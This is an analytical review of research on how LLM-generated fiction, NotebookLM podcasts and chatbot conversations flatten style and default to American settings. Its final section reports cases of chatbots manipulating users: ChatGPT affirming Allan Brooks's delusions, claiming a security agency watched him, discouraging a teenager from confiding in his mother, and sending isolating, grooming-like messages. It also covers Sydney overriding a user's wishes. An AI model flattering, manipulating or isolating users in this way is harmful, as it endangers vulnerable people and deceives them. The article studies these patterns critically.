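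The two sets of stories also differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. The model had to write 1,500 words about a nationality, so if it solved a minor problem early, it had to keep writing, while a Reddit writer could stop at the punchline. But Reddit is a fairly cautious comparison, because published fiction would probably have differed more from the AI stories. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models continue human stories and found the largest gap with professional literary fiction. The gap was smaller for stories from public platforms and stories written to prompts, which were already closer to the models' default rhythm. Witte's human stories came from a public platform and were written to prompts. Li and colleagues also found that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style, and that post-trained models write similar continuations whatever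 kind of story they start from. This strengthens the case that post-training is a cause of the sameness in the 11,800 stories.

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) had seen something similar in earlier models. They compared story arcs, turning points and emotional intensity, and described LLM stories as "homogeneously positive" and lacking in tension.

### Horst's crime novel

In early November 2026, the newspaper *Aftenposten* reported that six recent books by Jørn Lier Horst, one of Norway's most popular crime writers, showed signs of AI when run through Skrivera, an AI detector for Norwegian text. The best known of the six is *Den siste saken* (*The Last Case*), a 2025 bestseller. Horst replied that he had written all his books himself, had used ChatGPT for research and to improve his text, and stood by every word.

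Rettberg (2026), in *From action to static descriptions*, compared the novel with two earlier ones in the same series that Horst wrote well before ChatGPT. She used software that labels and counts parts of speech. Previous studies had found more nouns and adjectives in AI-generated text than in human writing, and fewer pronouns and verbs. She describes a shift in that direction in Horst's prose, along with more passages that describe a static setting without advancing the action. In the older books, readers learned about a place from what the characters did there. In an invented example, "The hallway was narrow and dark" only describes the setting, while "He felt his way along the hallway" conveys much the same setting through the detective's movement.

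She also found phrases typical of AI. According to Paul Graham Raven, in *the [noun] [verb]s the [other noun]*, one of them describes a character with two opposite traits that cancel each other out. Raven, who writes fiction without AI, recognised this as a lifelong habit of his own. Another sign is a higher frequency of words for parts of the body. Rettberg also noted this in *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Hachette withdrew in March 2026 after a detector flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. Such habits can support a suspicion about a text, but they are weak evidence of where any particular sentence came from.

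The detectors do not settle the matter either. Skrivera rated *The Last Case* 73% AI, but when Rettberg uploaded the novel to another detector, Pangram, it scored 34%. According to Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026), Horst says that Skrivera also gave 72% to the op-ed he wrote in his own defence. If he wrote the op-ed without ChatGPT, the tool is unreliable on his prose. The underlying difficulty is that two tools can reasonably give different scores to a sentence that Horst drafted and ChatGPT polished. How a novel is classified has practical consequences in Norway, where the state buys copies of most new books for public libraries. Arts Council Norway has announced that it will stop buying AI-generated novels unless the AI serves a specific aesthetic purpose.

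Horst's account and Rettberg's findings can both be true. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that when LLMs polish texts, they keep the core content but make the style more uniform. Variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model. Asking ChatGPT to improve a chapter could therefore change the prose without changing the story.

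Comparing three novels from one series has an advantage over the project's other studies, because the author, genre and language stay the same. The comparison can show that this book differs from the two earlier ones, but not that ChatGPT caused the difference, since Horst's style may have changed with age, a new editor or a plot that called for more description. With only two earlier books, it is also hard to know how much his novels normally vary. The obvious next step is to run the same counts on the whole series in order of publication and see whether the change is gradual or begins after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Even a sudden change would mainly be evidence about style, whereas Rettberg's hypothesis is about plot, which Horst says is his own.

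### StoryScope and newer models

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on plot. They took 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a large collection of digitised books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each one. Five models then wrote a story for every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. With the originals, this gave 61,608 stories averaging almost 5,000 words.

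Russell and colleagues compared the plots of 60,000 stories by having language models answer a questionnaire about each one. To write the questions, GPT-5.1 summarised 600 stories in a fixed template, compared the six versions of each, and proposed questions that would tell them apart, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. The researchers then trained a classifier on the answers to the 257 questions that do not concern style. It separated human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2%, averaged over the two classes.

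| Share of stories in which... | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| there are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| the narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| the protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| the resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| the protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| emotion comes through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |

Several of these figures match what the Bergen researchers found in much smaller samples. Refsum noticed the same habit of explaining the theme in the retold folktales. The bodily sensations could account for the body parts in Horst's recent prose. Russell and colleagues also report that Gemini's stories have extended denouements and that Claude's often have epilogues, which is consistent with the longer endings Witte found in an older OpenAI model. However, these are differences of degree, since more than half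 of the human stories also have no subplots.

The resolutions also complicate the "stability over change" in the title of Rettberg and Wigers's article. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in human stories with those generated by gpt-4o-mini and seven open models. The generated characters were more likely to change during the story and to be symbolic. Together, the two studies suggest that the stability is in the surroundings, such as a town that stays the same or returns to how it was while the heroine learns a lesson.

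The project's distinction between plot and surface requires such patterns to be independent of wording, and Russell and colleagues also tested this. They had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Such editing seems to leave a story's structure intact, and ChatGPT's polishing may likewise have left Horst's plots unchanged.

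One weakness of the study is that an LLM chose the questions and another LLM, which was also one of the five writers, answered them. People checked 240 of the answers and mostly agreed with them. The prompts are a bigger concern. A short premise inferred from a finished story leaves out most of its subplots, so a model that follows the premise closely will write a simpler story than the original. The human stories also came from published anthologies, while the models wrote theirs from a single prompt.

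*StoryScope* strongly supports Rettberg's general idea that LLM stories have regular structures deeper than style. It is only weak evidence that those structures are American, because it did not compare cultures. Its classifier confused Gemini, made by an American company, with DeepSeek, made by a Chinese one, more often than any other pair. Similar training data or similar post-training could explain this.

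The five models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the tidy plots and stated themes are not limited to gpt-4o-mini. The cheerfulness that Tian and colleagues described may be less persistent. Gemini 3 Flash set 88% of its stories in places classed as bleak and oppressive in the questionnaire, and GPT-5.4 tended to leave reconciliations ambiguous.

There is less evidence on later models. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on texts of about 250 words. The model's texts averaged about 2.4 for surprise, against 2.7 for human ones, but scored higher for coherence. When people rated eight suspense openings, the surprise scores were 3.38 against 3.52, a difference too small to mean much with so few stories. A 250-word opening has no room for a subplot or an ending, so these results don't show whether GPT-5.5 would still resolve a full-length story as neatly as its predecessors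 did.

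## AI-made podcasts and chatbot conversation

Two articles from 2026 extend the project's question beyond fiction, one to the podcasts that Google's NotebookLM generates from documents and the other to long conversations between people and chatbots. In both, the generated text addresses a particular person and has to hold their attention.

### Podcasts from uploaded documents

NotebookLM is a research tool that lets users upload documents, such as lecture notes or news articles, and ask questions about them. Google's LLM, Gemini, answers by combining the documents with what it learned in training, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In September 2024, Google added Audio Overviews, which turn the documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. Gemini writes a script, and text-to-speech software reads it out in a deeper, male-sounding voice and a higher, female-sounding one. Users could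 not customise the dialogue at first, which Steevens complained about in *Nobody needs AI-generated podcasts*.

Earlier research, mostly in medicine and education, treated these podcasts as a tool. *AI-generated podcasts* (Rettberg, 2025) analyses them as media. Rettberg borrowed a method that Gabriele de Seta calls "synthetic probes", in which the researcher feeds a system inputs chosen to reveal something about it. Four of her probes were texts far from the educated, middle-class American norm, and the fifth was a PDF containing only a space.

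| Uploaded document | What the podcast lost | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Papers for a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen, in Norwegian | Publicly funded education | An American university budget and talk of a crisis in the humanities |
| A rude Norwegian joke | The pun | Reflections on fairy tales |
| A 2013 blog post about rappers, in African American Vernacular English | The wordplay | Standard American English |
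| Jane Marcet's *Conversations on Chemistry*, a British textbook, in the 1817 edition | The characters and the careful teaching | Excitement and comparisons with modern science |
| A blank PDF | The fact that it was blank | Puzzles and conspiracies |

*A dataset of AI-generated podcasts created using NotebookLM* (Rettberg, 2026) provides the recordings and transcripts of one podcast for each of the four texts and twenty for the blank PDF. The team transcribed the podcasts with Otter.ai and tidied the transcripts by hand. Rettberg's analysis is mainly close reading, with a few simple measurements. Across 20 podcasts, the two hosts spoke for almost exactly the same time and switched fairly randomly between explaining and asking. Otter.ai is usually good at telling speakers apart, but it could not separate them. ZBW's *Google's AudioOverview feature* describes a podcast made from a research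 article in which the speakers similarly swap the roles of enthusiastic host and expert.

### The template

The podcasts follow much the same pattern. The hosts announce a "deep dive", express their excitement, and pick out two or three topics, linking them with generic phrases such as "here's the real kicker". They end by asking what the listener thinks or by encouraging curiosity. It is hard to tell how much of the conversation comes from an ordinary source document, but when the document is blank, all of it must come from the system.

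In one of the blank-PDF recordings, the deeper voice introduced the subject as "topic redacted, awaiting remaining source material". The other voice enthused about a passage in the document, but instead of the passage, it read out an instruction to include a detail or quotation that the listener would find memorable. In another recording, the model followed that instruction by inventing a quotation: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance." Rettberg searched the web and the books in archive.org and found no source for it. In a third, the quotation was just "xx", and the hosts discussed XX as a recurring motif. Rettberg explains this as drift. Once "xx" is in the script, the model predicts a mystery, because that is what usually follows an unexplained code.

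She concludes that Google combined fixed, rule-based text with an LLM that fills in the blanks. The order to include a memorable detail is strong evidence of written instructions. "Topic redacted" is weaker evidence, because a model that found no topic could have made up the phrase. Either way, as Rettberg acknowledges, people at Google decided much of how these podcasts sound. A structure that developers write into a prompt does not come from the model's training data, so the template is weak evidence for the project's hypothesis, however uniform the podcasts are.

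### A faculty board meeting moves to America

The podcast about Rettberg's own faculty is more useful, because some of its content could not have come from the document or an obvious instruction. The source was a set of formal papers in Norwegian for a meeting in September 2024, with numbered items, recommendations for votes and lists of attachments. Such papers are public in Norway, yet the podcast began by announcing the humanities department at "name of university, redacted to protect privacy". The hosts then promised a look behind the curtain and a different story from the headlines about the decline of the humanities. Rettberg again suspects drift, since the word "redacted" makes talk of secrets more likely.

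When the hosts turned to the contents, they reported that recruitment was down and jobs might be cut. But they said a new master's programme in sustainability was doing well, with applicants "both from here in the US and internationally". They described a pie chart of the budget with a big slice for tuition fees, a smaller one for government funding, and slivers for donations and grants. In fact, Norwegian public universities charge European students no tuition and receive very few donations. Most of their income comes from government funding, which depends partly on student numbers, and from external research funding.

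Rettberg calls this cultural mistranslation. The podcast translates the Norwegian into English and moves the content into an American setting. The pie chart is plausible, so a listener unfamiliar with Norwegian universities would have no reason to doubt it. Rettberg's preprint had "cultural translation" in its title, which the journal version, *AI-generated podcasts* (2026), changed to "mistranslation".

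The redaction may have contributed to the error. Rettberg suggests that the system might have translated and anonymised the papers before passing them to the podcast generator. In that case, the model would have had no country to work from and filled in the United States. That would still be an American default, as the hypothesis predicts, but it would not show that the model ignores a Norwegian setting when the text includes one. In the podcast about the joke, the hosts emphasised that it was Norwegian. Uploading papers from several countries, with and without place names, would show how much the redaction matters.

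The joke went wrong in another way. A man saves a fairy, receives three wishes, and uses the last one to ask for an insatiable *mus*, which in Norwegian can mean "mouse" or "vagina". He gets a mouse, which eats 34 meatballs. The pun does not exist in English, yet one host responds to the punchline with "I see where this is going". The hosts then explain the humour as a story about wish fulfilment, which they claim every culture has. Three wishes are one of the project's examples of a narrative archetype, and the hosts' conversation covers the archetype but not the pun. That fits the idea that LLMs pick up story patterns, although this pattern is not specifically American.

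With the rap blog, the hosts rewrote even direct quotations in Standard American English. Marcet's textbook is itself a conversation. When a pupil, Caroline, says that everything consists of fire, air, earth and water, her teacher tells her to forget this idea. The podcast replaces this patient correction with two hosts who find the science of 1817 "mind blowing" and never object to anything in their source.

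### Synthetic intimacy

Rettberg calls the hosts' manner synthetic intimacy, a simulated closeness to the listener. The hosts say "I see what you mean" and "I'm all ears", finish each other's sentences, and address a "you" that can be the other host or the listener. They attribute the Norwegian joke to "one of our listeners". Human podcasters use the same techniques, but they speak in their own accents to people they can imagine. Rettberg compares them with the presenters at the student radio station in Bergen where she worked in the 1990s, who knew their listeners were in Bergen and assumed most were students.

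Rettberg argues that a NotebookLM podcast is generic, even though its only audience is the person who uploaded the document. Only the document varies. The system has no information about the listener, and the voices, the enthusiasm and the American point of view stay the same. Early podcasts let small communities speak to their own members, and media scholars credit them with creating multiple public spheres. In Rettberg's view, NotebookLM copies the sound of those podcasts without the community. Other companies sell podcasts made with AI. One, Inception Point AI, makes 3,000 episodes a week at about a dollar each and profits from an episode if 20 people listen.

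Personalisation would not satisfy her either. If Google adapted each podcast to everything it knows about a listener, she writes, there would be no public sphere left. The two criticisms are compatible because she misses a group larger than one person and smaller than everybody. She also insists that the apparently placeless voice comes from particular models and training data. It may also come from a particular person. Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in February 2026 that the American broadcaster David Greene accuses Google of stealing his voice.

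Only one podcast was published for each of the four texts, so it is impossible to know whether a second attempt would also have placed the University of Bergen in America. The twenty recordings made from blank PDFs are better evidence that the podcasts follow a fixed form, but they may exaggerate how much the podcasts rely on mystery, since an empty document is itself mysterious. All the recordings also used the original "Deep Dive" format, but by late 2025 users could choose between four formats.

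In June 2026, Google moved NotebookLM to a newer model, Gemini 3.5, according to Sood (2026) in *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful*. Google renamed the product in July, as Woodward (2026) announced in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. Europa Press' *Gemini Notebook estrena conversaciones con la IA en tiempo real* (2026) reports that Google added live voice conversations in nearly 100 languages in September. That month it also added one-minute video summaries in more than 70 languages, along with three variants of English, according to AlternativeTo's *Gemini Notebook adds short video overviews in 70+ languages* (2026).

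Rettberg's description of the voices may therefore be out of date, but podcasts in new languages may still carry the same cultural assumptions. Glessmer (2026), who blogs about oceanography and teaching, expects complaints about voice and style to fade while the biases become harder to detect. A podcast that still described the faculty as funded by tuition fees would be more convincing in fluent Norwegian than in an American accent.

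### Affirmative narration

A listener's answer to a podcast host's question doesn't change the podcast, but a user's answer to a chatbot becomes part of the text that the model continues. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) examine the stories that develop in this way. The first author, Hanna-Riikka Roine of Tampere University, was an associate professor of digital culture in Bergen from 2024 to 2026.

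They studied the published transcript of Roose's conversation with Sydney and excerpts from two other sources. One was a newspaper account of the three weeks in May 2025 when Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, came to believe he and ChatGPT had discovered a new mathematical framework. The other was a set of lawsuits against OpenAI over the suicides of five people aged 16 to 48.

Affirmative narration is their term for storytelling that moves forward by affirming the user. It has three parts. The user comes to see the chatbot as an intelligent and reliable character. The conversation takes on a "masterplot", a familiar story template with roles for both sides. Character and plot together then isolate the user from other people. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, had a simple version of the first two. It imitated a psychotherapist by repeating the user's keywords and asking generic questions,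 which also cast the user as a client. Its script was fixed, whereas an LLM can move from one masterplot to another without the user noticing, as ChatGPT did with Brooks.

| What Brooks did | What ChatGPT generated | Masterplot |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted his ideas because he had not finished high school | Examples of great minds such as Faraday and Leonardo | The lone inventor |
| Asked for proof of practical uses | Simulations that seemed to crack standard encryption, and an urgent call to warn people | The techno-thriller |
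| Grew suspicious when agencies and companies did not react | A claim that a security agency was probably watching him | The conspiracy |

Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence and compared it to J.A.R.V.I.S., the butler-like AI in the *Iron Man* films. He escaped the delusion by consulting Gemini, which told him that he had seen an LLM generate a convincing but false narrative.

Researchers usually measure sycophancy more narrowly. In a typical test, they ask a model a factual question, add a user's wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in. Roine and colleagues see this agreement as only the first half of "yes, and", the improv rule that actors should accept an idea and then build on it. The second half matters more to them because it gives the user a part in the plot and a reason to continue. Grosser describes a small-scale version in *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope”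 and How It Keeps You Talking*, in which ChatGPT wraps its answers in praise and a follow-up question. Human improvisers also develop a story through resistance, but Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots only affirm, and so call the chatbots' principle "yes, and yes".

The Brooks case suggests that affirming a user's role in a story is different from agreeing with their latest message. When Brooks expressed doubts, ChatGPT argued him out of them, affirming his role as the hero over his better judgement. Similarly, according to his family's lawsuit, 16-year-old Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he wanted to talk to his mother about how he felt, and it advised him not to for now. A test that counts agreement with false statements would miss both exchanges.

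Sydney fits the concept less well. Its declaration of love followed a message in which Roose said he trusted and liked the chatbot, but much of its later output contradicted him or ignored his wishes. Roine and colleagues write that his question about a rake finally broke the cycle, but the cycle soon resumed.

Brooks's plots never reached a resolution, whereas the stories in Rettberg and Wigers's study usually did. The task probably explains much of the difference, since a 1,500-word story needs an ending and a conversation can continue for as long as the user replies. Roine and colleagues make a stronger claim, that training to maximise engagement taught chatbots to use masterplots, but close reading cannot establish this. OpenAI did say that training on user feedback was partly responsible for the sycophancy of an April 2025 GPT-4o update, but it withdrew the update after about a week,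 before most or all of Brooks's three weeks of conversation.

Roine and colleagues also trace some patterns to the training data, which they could not inspect. They think ChatGPT's isolating messages resemble online grooming, and that the data probably contains many such conversations. In the dialogues of Raine and of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, they see a story in which a brave struggle leads to a deserved death, and they assume the model learned this too. These are plausible guesses about archetypes, but they are little help in understanding national culture. The article's closest example of an American plot is the lone inventor, because US patent law developed around such stories. However, Brooks is Canadian, and the article includes no comparison with users from a more distant culture.

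Roine and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of excerpts is another limitation. Brooks now campaigns for responsible use of LLMs, and the families' lawyers quoted passages that supported their case. Roine and colleagues do not try to decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. The excerpts show that affirmative narration occurs, but they also claim that its mechanisms are present in all interactions with such chatbots. Testing that claim would require a sample of ordinary conversations.

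Roine and colleagues want people to learn to recognise these mechanisms. Readers know when they have opened a novel, and live-action role-players use safe words and debriefings to stop a character's feelings from affecting their own lives. Chatbot conversations have no such conventions, and nobody else shares the experience. Technical knowledge may not be enough to protect people, since Shamblin had studied computer science and Joe Ceccanti, another of the five, had taught people in his community to use ChatGPT. The article does not test whether knowledge of masterplots would protect them better.
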